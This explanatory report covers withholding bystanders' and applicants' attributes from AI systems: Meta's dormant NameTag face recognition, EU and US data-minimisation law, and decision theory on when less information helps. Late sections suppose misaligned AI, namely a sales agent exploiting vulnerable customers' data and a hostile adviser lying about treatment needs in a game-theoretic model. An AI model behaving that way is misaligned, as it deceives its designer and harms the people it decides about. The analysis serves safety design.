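# Withholding Third-Party Attributes from AI Systems as a Safety Design Choice

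## What is withheld, from which systems, and why

AI systems take in information about people who never chose to use them. The camera in smart glasses captures whoever walks past, and a hiring tool scores applicants who had no say in whether the employer bought it. Designers can withhold some of this information, such as faces, names, ages or diagnoses. Withholding means designing a system so that a fact about a person does not reach the component that makes the decision. It is different from telling that component to ignore the fact.

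### Meta's NameTag

Meta faced this choice publicly in June 2026. It sells camera-equipped glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, which work with a phone app called Meta AI. At the start of the month, WIRED reported that the app contained dormant face-recognition code, known inside Meta as NameTag. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) summarised the findings on 4 June. Meta had added the core components as early as January to the app, which had more than 50 million downloads. They included three AI models on users' phones. One detected a face, another cropped the image to it, and the third turned the crop into biometric data that the app could check against "faceprints" stored on the phone. The feature would apparently alert the wearer to a match if Meta switched it on. A May version of the app renamed the feature "Connections"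 and invited users to remember people they had met.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation, inspected the app's code and confirmed the report. Each faceprint was a series of 2,048 numbers representing the position of a person's facial features. Once active, the feature would make a faceprint of every new face in view and compare it with all the faceprints in the user's database. It would have to do this for strangers too, because the software can only identify a face as unfamiliar by making a faceprint and finding no match. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the system also stored unrecognised faces locally. The code was dormant but functional. EFF described how another researcher connected a phone to a computer in debug mode and added a face by hand with a few commands, after which the glasses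 detected that face when it came into view.

Meta called the report sensational. In the fullest version of its statement, given in Dupré's *Meta Furious Over Bombshell Smart Glasses Revelation*, Meta said that the code was evidence of exploration, that "nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made", that any launch would be fully transparent, and that it was not building a central face database. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, complained that WIRED had waited until its fourth paragraph to mention that the feature was not enabled. The two sides largely agreed that Meta had put the feature's code on a great many phones but had not released the feature.

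*VICTORY*, EFF's post of 8 June (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), announced that Meta had removed the NameTag code. An app update of 5 June, less than 48 hours after the story broke, appeared to have taken out the recognition models, the databases and the "Person recognized" alerts. Constantin noted that Meta denied any link between the timing and the report. EFF welcomed the removal but was not reassured, because Meta had refused to tell WIRED whether NameTag might return or what it had done with any data from internal testing. EFF objected to the feature itself, which in its view would make Meta's customers into "a distributed surveillance machine", and to relying on the company's good will alone to keep such a feature out. It asked for enforceable privacy laws that let individuals sue.

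The distrust had some history. Meta shut down an earlier face-tagging feature on Facebook in 2021, and it settled claims over the feature for $650 million in a class action and $1.4 billion with the state of Texas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported on an internal memo in which Meta planned to launch facial recognition in its glasses when likely critics would be busy with other things. By April, Dupré writes, 75 organisations had signed a letter calling NameTag "a red line society must not cross".

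### Whose attributes, and which ones

A third party is a person whom an AI system affects or perceives but who is not its developer, operator or user, such as a job applicant whose résumé an employer feeds to a screening model. A bystander is a third party who is within range of a system's sensors but is not the subject of its task, such as a stranger at the next table when someone asks their glasses to translate a menu. If the glasses run face recognition on the stranger, the stranger becomes a subject of the task, whether or not they ever find out.

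Meta seems to have spent some time considering which third parties to include. MacRumors (2026) reported in February that one option was to recognise people the wearer already knew through a Meta platform, and another was to recognise people the wearer might not know but who had a public account on a Meta site such as Instagram. The feature would reportedly not let wearers look up just anyone.

An attribute is a fact about a person, either their identity (who they are) or a trait such as age, sex, ethnicity, health or religion. For example, if a man at a bus stop is David Okafor and is about seventy, being David Okafor is his identity and being about seventy is a trait.

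Designers can often separate a person's identity from their attributes. A delivery robot has good reason to slow down near children, so it needs to detect that a child is there, but not identify which child. A bank must know which customer is asking for a loan, but its credit model may do without the customer's ethnicity. Many tasks need neither kind of information. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) describes OOrion, an app for the company's glasses that helps blind and low-vision people locate objects, read text and detect obstacles, none of which depends on knowing who else is in the room.

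The separation between identity and traits is imperfect, though. A system with a search tool can look up a named person's traits, and with enough traits it may be able to pick out one person. "A seventy-year-old priest with a guide dog" could describe several people in a large city but probably describes exactly one in a village. Even without a name, a faceprint is enough to establish that the woman in the shop today is the woman who was there on Tuesday.

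How an attribute gets into a system matters as much as what the attribute is. Direct exposure means that the system's input contains the attribute as an explicit field, face, name or label. A résumé with a line for date of birth directly exposes the applicant's age. Even with that line removed, a degree awarded in 1979 still gives the age to within a few years. This is residual inference, in which a person or a model can work out a removed attribute from what remains.

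A proxy is a remaining feature that correlates with a withheld attribute, as a language listed on a résumé correlates with ethnicity. A proxy can affect a system's decisions even if no step in the system infers the attribute. For example, a screening model that has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants who list Tagalog will disadvantage Filipino applicants. Proxies often remain after the attribute is removed, so a designer has to test for them.

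### Three designs

The most direct design is one in which the system never receives the attribute. On 23 September 2026, a few months after NameTag, Meta announced its first smart glasses without a camera. Campbell (2026), in *Meta announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera*, called this one way to avoid the trouble over surreptitious recording. The glasses start at $349 and handle music, calls and AI functions, according to TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras, and the privacy backlash* (2026). Privacy may not have been the goal, because Meta began work on the product well before the backlash and originally seems to have wanted lower weight and a lower price, according to Techsponential's analyst report *Meta Connect 2026* (2026). Whatever the motive, the glasses can't capture a bystander's appearance, but they have microphones for calls and can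 still pick up a nearby voice or a name spoken aloud.

Leaving out the camera is also hard to reverse, because a software update cannot add one. Meta, by contrast, removed NameTag with an update and could restore it with another. A designer can also withhold an attribute while keeping the camera, for example by adding a filter that blurs every face before the image reaches the model. The model then receives no faces except those the filter misses.

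In another design, the system receives the attribute, but its developer trains it not to use it or not to state it. For example, a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in text, might be trained not to say whose face is in a photograph, even when the face is clear. This is not strictly withholding, since the attribute reaches the component that decides, but it is the obvious alternative, and anyone deciding whether to withhold will have to compare the two. Training a model not to state an attribute also doesn't ensure that the model won't use it. A model could refuse to mention an applicant's ethnicity and still rank applicants differently because of it.

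The remaining design gives the system the attribute only when the task needs it. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described something close to this in a July 2026 interview, a month after the company removed NameTag. Social Media Today reports that, under the proposal, the glasses would name someone only if the wearer had met them in person while wearing the glasses, and either that person had introduced themselves or the wearer had asked the device to remember them. The records would stay encrypted on the wearer's device.

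Whether that counts as withholding depends on the component. If the new version worked as the June code did, the recogniser would still make a faceprint of every passer-by to check whether they were on the list. Most would not be, and the wearer, and any assistant that answers the wearer's questions, would receive no information about them. A claim that a product "does not identify strangers" can therefore be true of its output even if the product processes strangers' faces, so it helps to ask which part of any such design receives the attribute, when, and what happens to it afterwards.

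Some privacy measures resemble withholding but do not limit what the system receives. Meta's glasses light an LED while recording, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in July that the company was updating its second-generation glasses to shut off the camera if someone had tampered with the LED or destroyed it. The light alerts bystanders but does not reduce what the camera records of them. Techsponential describes another approach, which it attributes to Apple's new summary tools for the Apple Watch, in which what the device records is used only as context for the AI, never in a form that humans can view and never for training. The AI still receives all of the footage.

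### Reasons and costs

People give four reasons for withholding third parties' attributes. Privacy, which dominated the NameTag dispute, rests largely on consent. The wearer of the glasses can accept terms of use, but a person across the street cannot, and may not know that there is anything to accept. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to Meta, dated 17 March, asking how the company would obtain express consent from everyone whose biometric data the glasses captured, including bystanders. Mario Trujillo, an EFF attorney quoted by TechCentral.ie, raised the same difficulty in June, although he saw no liability while the feature stayed unreleased. Some people would be harmed more than others by the loss of privacy. EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026) relays a warning from more than 70 advocacy groups that abuse victims,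 immigrants and protesters, among others, rely on being practically anonymous in public. In some jurisdictions the law also requires data minimisation, which means limiting personal data to what a stated purpose needs.

Another reason to withhold attributes is to prevent discrimination. A model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity cannot apply a rule that mentions ethnicity. Designers hope it will then judge applicants on the remaining information, as an orchestra does when it auditions players behind a screen. The standard objection is that the remaining information may include proxies for ethnicity.

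Withholding might also limit what users can do with a system. Biometric Update reports that the senators also argued in their letter that glasses with face recognition could link a face in public to a name, a workplace and a profile within seconds, with risks of stalking, harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them). In 2024, two Harvard students identified strangers in Boston by combining Ray-Ban Meta glasses with PimEyes, a face-search service, according to MacRumors. The glasses supplied the pictures and PimEyes did the face recognition, so a designer worried about this kind of misuse has to think about where the images can go as well as what the built-in assistant may say.

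The fourth reason is that the system may be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour pursues something other than what its designer intends. For example, a sales agent built to match customers with suitable products might in effect have learned to close deals by any means that work. If it receives its prospects' ages and medical histories, it can pick out the confused and the recently bereaved and press hardest on them. Without those attributes it may still be pushy, but it is less able to target vulnerable people. Withholding attributes can limit this harm even if nobody has detected the misalignment, which is a large part of its appeal as a safety measure.

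Withholding also has two main drawbacks. The first is that it may reduce utility, which is how well a system still does its task after withholding, on some stated measure. Some tasks depend mostly on the withheld attribute. Bosworth made this argument for recognition. He said that the top request Meta gets from blind users is to know which of the people they know are in the room with them, and that a veterans' group working with traumatic brain injuries had asked for help remembering whom they were talking to and how they knew them. Bosworth has a product to promote, and he was recalling customer requests, not reporting measurements. Still, it is easy to see why a blind person would want this help, and a system that never receives identity cannot provide it.

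The other cost is that a system, or the people responsible for it, may be unable to protect someone or to check how the system treats them. If a chatbot has no information that the person in a photograph is a child, it cannot apply any stricter rules it has for images of children. Similarly, an auditor cannot check whether a screening model rejects women more often than equally qualified men if the employer has erased applicants' sex from every record. The employer could instead keep that information in a separate file that only the auditor opens. The model would never receive it, but the employer would again hold the data, with any privacy risk that carries.

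## What data protection law requires a designer to leave out

The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Its data minimisation principle, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. To apply this principle to an attribute, a designer has to decide whether it is personal data, whose purpose it serves, whether that purpose needs it, and whether it belongs to a class with extra protection. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of attributes outright. The United States has no general federal counterpart to either law, so what a designer must leave out there depends heavily on the state.

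### Is it personal data?

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A photograph of an unnamed stranger qualifies if someone could identify the stranger by means they are reasonably likely to use. Collection counts as processing, so glasses that blur faces a tenth of a second after capturing them have processed personal data by then. The blurring helps with compliance, but the GDPR still applies.

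Designers often replace names with codes before passing records on, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. Someone who holds the key can still match each code to a person. In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on such data in EDPS v SRB. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the case. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the bank's resolution. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

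The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for every recipient. If Deloitte had no realistic way to work out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. It was still personal data for the SRB, which had collected it. When the SRB collected the comments, it had to tell the commenters who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. The Court added that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator need not examine the opinion's content or effects to establish that link.

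The case concerned the regulation that binds EU institutions, but its definition of personal data matches the GDPR's. Suppose a retailer strips names from customers' complaints and sends the text to an outside company's language model. The retailer keeps all its duties, while the model company may have none under the GDPR, but only if it cannot identify the customers. That is doubtful if the complaints mention a village and an unusual job and the model can search the web.

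### Whose purpose is it?

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. For smart glasses that could be the wearer, the manufacturer or both.

The wearer may be exempt, because under Article 2(2)(c) the GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity. The Court of Justice limited this exemption in 2014, in a case under the GDPR's predecessor. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put a camera under the eaves of his house after someone broke his windows, and it also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The Court held that the exemption did not cover him, because the camera partly monitored public space and so pointed outwards from his private setting. The filming could still be lawful, but he needed a legal justification, and the Court noted that protecting his property and family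 could supply one.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this to cameras generally in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*. The law firm Hunton stresses in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices* that the exemption is narrow for video surveillance. The Board accepted that it covers a tourist who films a holiday to show to friends and family, and a mountain biker who records a descent with an action camera. It does not cover posting the footage where anyone can watch it.

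Smart glasses do not fit neatly into these examples. A wearer who films a birthday dinner resembles the tourist, but one whose assistant analyses everyone in a tram carriage, all day, looks more like Mr Ryneš, except that the camera moves. A designer would be unwise to build a product that relies on the exemption covering the second use.

Even where the household exemption applies, it covers only the individual. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles), the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. If a company's servers receive the wearer's images and the company decides what to do with them, the company needs its own justification. A firm that sells a camera and never handles the footage may not be a controller. The GDPR encourages such manufacturers to design for privacy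 but does not require them to.

### Is each attribute necessary?

The best worked example of a necessity test is a dispute over customers' titles. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets, required online customers to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021 because it considered addressing customers by title normal practice. Mousse challenged that decision before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Court gave its judgment, *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025), on 9 January.

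Under Article 6 of the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis from a closed list. One is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person. The Court held that the data must be objectively indispensable to something integral to the service, and that the controller must be able to show why the contract's main object could not be achieved without it. It is not enough for the data to be useful or mentioned in the contract.

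The Court then considered whether a contract for rail transport required the customer's title. Carrying out the contract involves writing to customers, to send the ticket or warn of a change, and a company may reasonably want to write politely. But it can do that with a generic greeting that doesn't refer to gender. SNCF Connect apparently already did so in some messages, and a customer who selected the wrong title could still have travelled. Since a workable and less intrusive alternative existed, the title was not necessary.

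At the hearing, SNCF Connect offered another purpose. Some night trains have carriages reserved for passengers of one gender, and staff who assist disabled passengers may need to know a passenger's gender. The Court did not dismiss this purpose, but it held that the company could ask only passengers who wanted those services, not people travelling by day without assistance. This is similar to giving an AI system an attribute only when the task needs it.

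The other possible basis was the company's legitimate interests. A controller can rely on this basis only if it has a legitimate interest and tells people about it when collecting their data, the processing is strictly necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Marketing can be a legitimate interest, but the Court thought that first names and surnames would probably be enough to personalise a message. SNCF Connect and the French government argued that judges should consider national customs when assessing necessity, but the Court rejected this argument. *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, also mentions the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity as a reason customers' rights might prevail.

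The Conseil d'État applied the answer on 31 July 2025. Its summary, *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, reports that the court annulled the CNIL's decision and sent the complaint back for review. The judges accepted that many customers expect a title, but found that SNCF Connect could satisfy them with an optional box, so a compulsory one went further than necessary. They also found no evidence that leaving titles off tickets would make it harder to identify passengers during checks.

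Processing bystanders' data is harder to justify. The contract basis applies only if the person whose data it is has a contract or is about to make one, which is not true of a stranger in view of someone's smart glasses. That usually leaves consent, which is hard to obtain from a crowd, or legitimate interests, which require a balancing test. The balance depends partly on what people reasonably expect, and most people on a tram do not expect a company to analyse their faces.

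Article 25 makes data minimisation a design duty. A controller must adopt technical and organisational measures that put minimisation into effect, both when it chooses the means of processing and during the processing, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the risks. By default, it must process only the data needed for each specific purpose. For video, the EDPB recommended masking or scrambling areas that are irrelevant to the surveillance. It also advised controllers to avoid equipment with functions they do not need, such as zoom or audio recording, and to switch off any such functions that are included. Because the duty depends partly on cost and the state of the art, a filter that was once too expensive to require may become compulsory as its price falls.

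### Attributes with special protection

Article 9 prohibits processing certain classes of data unless an exception applies. The classes are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to uniquely identify a person. Age and sex are not on the list. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, and substantial public interest.

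An ordinary video of a street does not automatically fall under Article 9, even though it shows people's skin colour and perhaps a headscarf or a wheelchair. The EDPB considers that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not in itself health data, but Article 9 applies once the controller uses the footage to deduce sensitive information, such as someone's health. Filming lawfully therefore does not excuse a company whose model infers illness from gait.

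The Board gives the example of a shop whose camera estimates customers' age and gender to choose which advertisement to show. Article 9 does not apply if the system creates no template that could single out an individual, though the shop must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. In another of the Board's examples, a hotel wants an alert when a VIP walks in. The VIPs have explicitly consented to face recognition, but the system has to scan every other guest to find them, and the Board considered this scanning unlawful unless those guests also consent.

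NameTag would have worked much like the hotel's system. On the Board's reasoning, a promise to name only people who agreed to be named does not solve the problem for people who have not agreed. The company also cannot argue that strangers made their biometric data public by going outdoors, because the Board rejected the idea that entering a camera's range makes sensitive data public.

### What the AI Act forbids

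The AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Three of the practices prohibited by Article 5 concern what a system may learn about third parties. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The ban on face scraping covers AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. It targets search engines that can identify any face. Its wording does not obviously cover a library of faceprints built from a wearer's own camera, which is neither the internet nor CCTV, so the GDPR is still the main legal obstacle to such a library.

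The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use an individual's biometric data, such as the face or voice, to deduce race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for some police work. The list is close to that in Article 9 of the GDPR but not the same:

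| Attribute | Special class under GDPR Article 9? | Does the AI Act ban inferring it from biometric data? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, by faceprint | Yes | No, but separate rules cover remote identification |
| Race | Yes | Yes |
| Religion, political opinions, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Yes | No |
| Age, sex | No | No |

An inference marked "no" in the last column may still be unlawful. Guessing a stranger's illness from their face, for example, would need an exception under Article 9.

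The third ban, which is often described too broadly, stops police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with narrow exceptions such as searching for abducted people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a database. The ban does not apply to shops or makers of consumer gadgets. For them, such systems are legal but high-risk under the Act, so providers must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Face recognition in glasses would plausibly count as remote biometric identification.

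### Permission to use sensitive data against bias

The AI Act also contains a rule that favours letting someone see the attribute. Checking a model for ethnic bias usually takes data on ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR makes difficult to use. The original Act therefore let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models and to organisations that deploy AI.

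The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting or correcting bias, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for that purpose. The developer must pseudonymise the sensitive data, limit its reuse, restrict access to authorised people and document that access, and record why no other data would suffice. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may not share the data with other parties, which seems to make it awkward to involve an independent auditor.

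Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data in a test, but not in the deployed model's decisions. An employer can therefore keep applicants' ethnicity in a separate audit file, but only for a limited time. Sex and age are outside Article 9, so the employer does not need Article 4a to hold them, but it still needs an ordinary legal basis.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed so far

"Digital Omnibus" refers to two EU proposals, but only the one on AI has become law. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. It leaves the three bans described above unchanged and adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

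The larger change was to delay the Act's high-risk duties. For the uses in Annex III, which include biometrics and recruitment, the duties were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally face the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that launches face recognition in Europe during 2027 might avoid the high-risk rules for some time, but it would have to comply with the GDPR from the first day.

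The other omnibus would amend the GDPR itself and is still under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, among other changes, to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the person. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) both report that the member states want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation.

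The outcome is hard to predict. In *Ranking* (2026), the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of the European Parliament on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. In mid-November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page on the German site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. It also cited a trade union institute's study that found the Commission's version would weaken workers' data rights. A designer working in December 2026 should apply Articles 5, 9 and 25 as they stand rather than rely on a looser definition that may never be adopted.

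### The United States

Three states show how much American rules differ. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is mainly a consent law. Before a private company or individual collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing, state the purpose and retention period, and obtain a written release. The collector need not show that the task requires a face scan. The act matters so much because individuals can sue, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. It was the basis of the class action over Facebook's face tagging. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric by the same method.

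Whether the act protects bystanders depends on whether the data taken from their faces can identify them. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook had converted his face into a "face signature", a string of numbers, to check it against its users' stored templates. The federal appeals court accepted that the act can protect people who are not users, but it ruled for Meta because the signatures could not identify him and so were not biometric identifiers. This is nearly the opposite of the European Board's view of the hotel guests. The ruling may be of limited help to a product like NameTag, which stored unrecognised faces and might have been able to recognise the same stranger later.

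The California Consumer Privacy Act contains a true minimisation rule. A business may collect and use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, this depends partly on what the consumer would reasonably expect, and businesses must consider the minimum information needed and the possible harm to consumers. "Consumer" means any California resident, including a bystander or a job applicant. The rule resembles the GDPR's but gives businesses somewhat more room to rely on purposes set out in their privacy notices.

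Maryland went further with its Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025 and has covered companies' processing since April 2026. A company may collect ordinary personal data only if it is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service that the consumer requested. For sensitive data, which includes biometric data, ethnic origin, religion, health and data about a known child, the standard is "strictly necessary". In both cases, the request must come from the person whom the data describes. When someone wearing smart glasses requests face recognition, a passer-by has made no such request, so it is difficult to see how the passer-by's faceprint could ever be strictly necessary. Obtaining consent does not exempt the company from this test. However, only the state can enforce the act, and the act does not protect people acting in an employment context, so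 it does little for job applicants facing a screening model.

Older recording laws also apply to glasses, but they deal with conversations. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, points out that federal law generally allows recording if one participant consents, while states including California, Illinois and Pennsylvania require everyone's consent. These rules are designed for a definite group of people talking to each other, and Collins argues that they don't work in a subway car where the camera records dozens of strangers. They also regulate the recording, whereas much of the harm from glasses comes from what software extracts from it. Recording a silent scene could be as lawful with a device that names everybody in it as with a holiday camera.

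### What "necessary" leaves open

What counts as necessary depends on the purpose, and under most of these laws the designer defines the purpose. The glasses don't need strangers' identities to describe a wearer's surroundings, but they do, almost by definition, to tell the wearer who is nearby. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR limits the designer's choice by requiring purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate, and European regulators advised as early as 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. In Mousse, the Court also looked to the main object of the contract rather than the company's preferred wording. But minimisation is a weak constraint on a company that honestly builds a product around an attribute, and the legal basis and Article 9 will be greater concerns. Maryland's rule is stronger on this point because the purpose must come from the person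 described.

The other gap is that a system can infer an attribute it was never given. When the Court of Justice suggested that SNCF Connect could use just first names and surnames, it did not consider that a first name often reveals gender. Most people, and any language model, would guess that a customer called Marie is a woman even if she gave no title. This is not a mistake on the judgment's own terms, because the question was whether the company needed the title, and it did not.

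European law does address inference elsewhere. The definition of personal data depends on whether someone could work out a person's identity. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' published declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that a partner's name counts as sensitive data if it indirectly reveals the official's sexual orientation. A company that computes customers' gender from their names is carrying out new processing, which it must justify. But minimisation lacks a test of the whole set of retained data. A designer can defend each field as necessary and still leave the model with a postcode, a first name and a shopping history that together reveal ethnicity fairly reliably. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing. That assessment would be a sensible place to report such a test, but Article 35 does not require the test itself.

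## When less information leads to better decisions

Data minimisation makes a designer ask whether a task needs an attribute. The designer can also ask whether the system would decide better without it. A single rational decision-maker would not, because free information never lowers its expected payoff. So if withholding an attribute does improve decisions, at least one of the assumptions behind that result must have failed, and several often fail with AI systems.

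### Why free information should not hurt

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to give patients a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't need it is worth −1, and not treating a patient is worth 0. The doctor knows only that 40% of these patients need it. Treating everyone would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient on average, so the doctor treats no one and gets 0.

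Now the doctor learns whether each patient is over sixty. Half of them are, and 70% of that half need the treatment, compared with 10% of the younger half. Treating only the over-sixties is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for each of them, or 0.2 per patient across the whole group. If the figures had been 45% and 35% instead, the doctor would still have treated no one, so knowing patients' ages would have been worth nothing. Knowing them wouldn't have done any harm either, because the doctor could ignore them.

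The general result is an inequality:

E[ maxₐ E(u | a, X) ] ≥ maxₐ E(u | a)

Here a is an action, u is the payoff and X is the attribute. On the right, the decision-maker picks the single action with the highest expected payoff. On the left, the decision-maker first learns X and picks the best action for that value, and the outer E averages over the values of X. The inequality holds because, for each value of X, the best action given that value does at least as well as the action that is best without X, so it does at least as well on average too. The left side is strictly larger if there is some chance that X will make a different action strictly better.

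The British statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the argument to people who learn something without becoming certain of it.

In papers published in 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise or merging values. Blackwell proved that every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original as with the garbled version, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. Blurring a face, rounding an age to the nearest decade and deleting a field are all garblings, so withholding information in these ways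 can't improve an ideal decision-maker's choices and may make them worse.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The inequality uses only one payoff, u, which is the decision-maker's. Information helps the decision-maker increase u, which is good for the designer only if the designer wants the same thing. For example, the pushy sales agent described earlier will close more deals if it has information about which customers are confused.

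The theorem also assumes that other people don't change their behavior in response to the information being collected. If patients find out that a triage model reads their messages, some will stop mentioning how much they drink, and the model may end up with worse information than if it had no access to the messages.

Collecting the information also has to have no downside. Collecting a faceprint creates legal duties and the risk of a breach. Most of the harm from a breach falls on the person whose face it is, and the decision-maker's payoff may not include that harm at all.

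Finally, the decision-maker must use the information correctly, by updating a definite set of probabilities and then choosing the best action. A screening model trained on a handful of Filipino applicants may learn a chance pattern and do worse than it would have without the attribute. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision theories, the theorem does not carry over even to careful reasoners if their beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and goes through the proof's assumptions.

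Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, discusses the apparent conflict between the principle that people should use all their evidence and the anti-discrimination demand that employers disregard an applicant's sex. Part of the conflict is about goals, since society may not want hiring to depend on who an employer expects to be most profitable.

### An adviser that may be hostile

The assumption of a shared goal fails most badly if the AI wants the opposite of what the designer wants. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who does not know whether the AI is fully aligned or fully hostile in this sense. Full hostility is a stronger kind of misalignment than pursuing something the designer did not intend.

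The payoffs are the same as in the doctor example. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment, but only the AI knows how that need relates to some further attribute. The designer chooses which attribute to give the AI, the AI reports how need varies with it, and the designer treats every group in which at least half the patients reportedly need treatment. A hostile AI can lie, but the designer will catch the lie if the report contradicts what the designer already knows.

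Suppose 40% of a population needs treatment and an attribute also splits people 40/60. In the best case, the 40% with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer treats them and gets +0.4. In the worst case, the same people need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the 40% group does and that two-thirds of the 60% group do. This report fits the known total because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the 60% group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6. Without the attribute, the designer treats no one and gets 0.

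The outcome is better when fewer people need treatment. Suppose 25% of people need it and the attribute separates 1% of people from the other 99%. A hostile AI can get the 1% treated by claiming that they all need it. It can't get the 99% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them (49.5% of the population) need treatment, and the designer knows that the true figure is 25%. The AI can therefore cause at most 1% of people to be mistreated. An aligned AI can also help at most 1%, so the designer gives up as much potential benefit as risk.

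These extreme cases depend on luck as well as on the AI, since the +0.4 requires an attribute that happens to match need perfectly. If the attribute instead has nothing to do with need, 40% of people in each group need treatment. An aligned AI would report this, the designer would treat no one, and the payoff would be 0. A hostile AI could tell the same lie as before and get the 60% group treated, for a payoff of 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.12. An irrelevant attribute can therefore only do harm in this setting, which is a reason to withhold attributes that look irrelevant, even though an ideal decision-maker could safely ignore them.

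### How much trust makes revealing worthwhile

In the earlier population, where 40% need treatment, let m be the probability that the AI is misaligned. If the designer reveals the 40/60 attribute and assumes the best case from an aligned AI and the worst from a misaligned one, the expected payoff is 0.4(1 − m) − 0.6m = 0.4 − m. If the only options were to reveal or withhold the attribute, the designer should reveal it when m is below 40% and withhold it otherwise.

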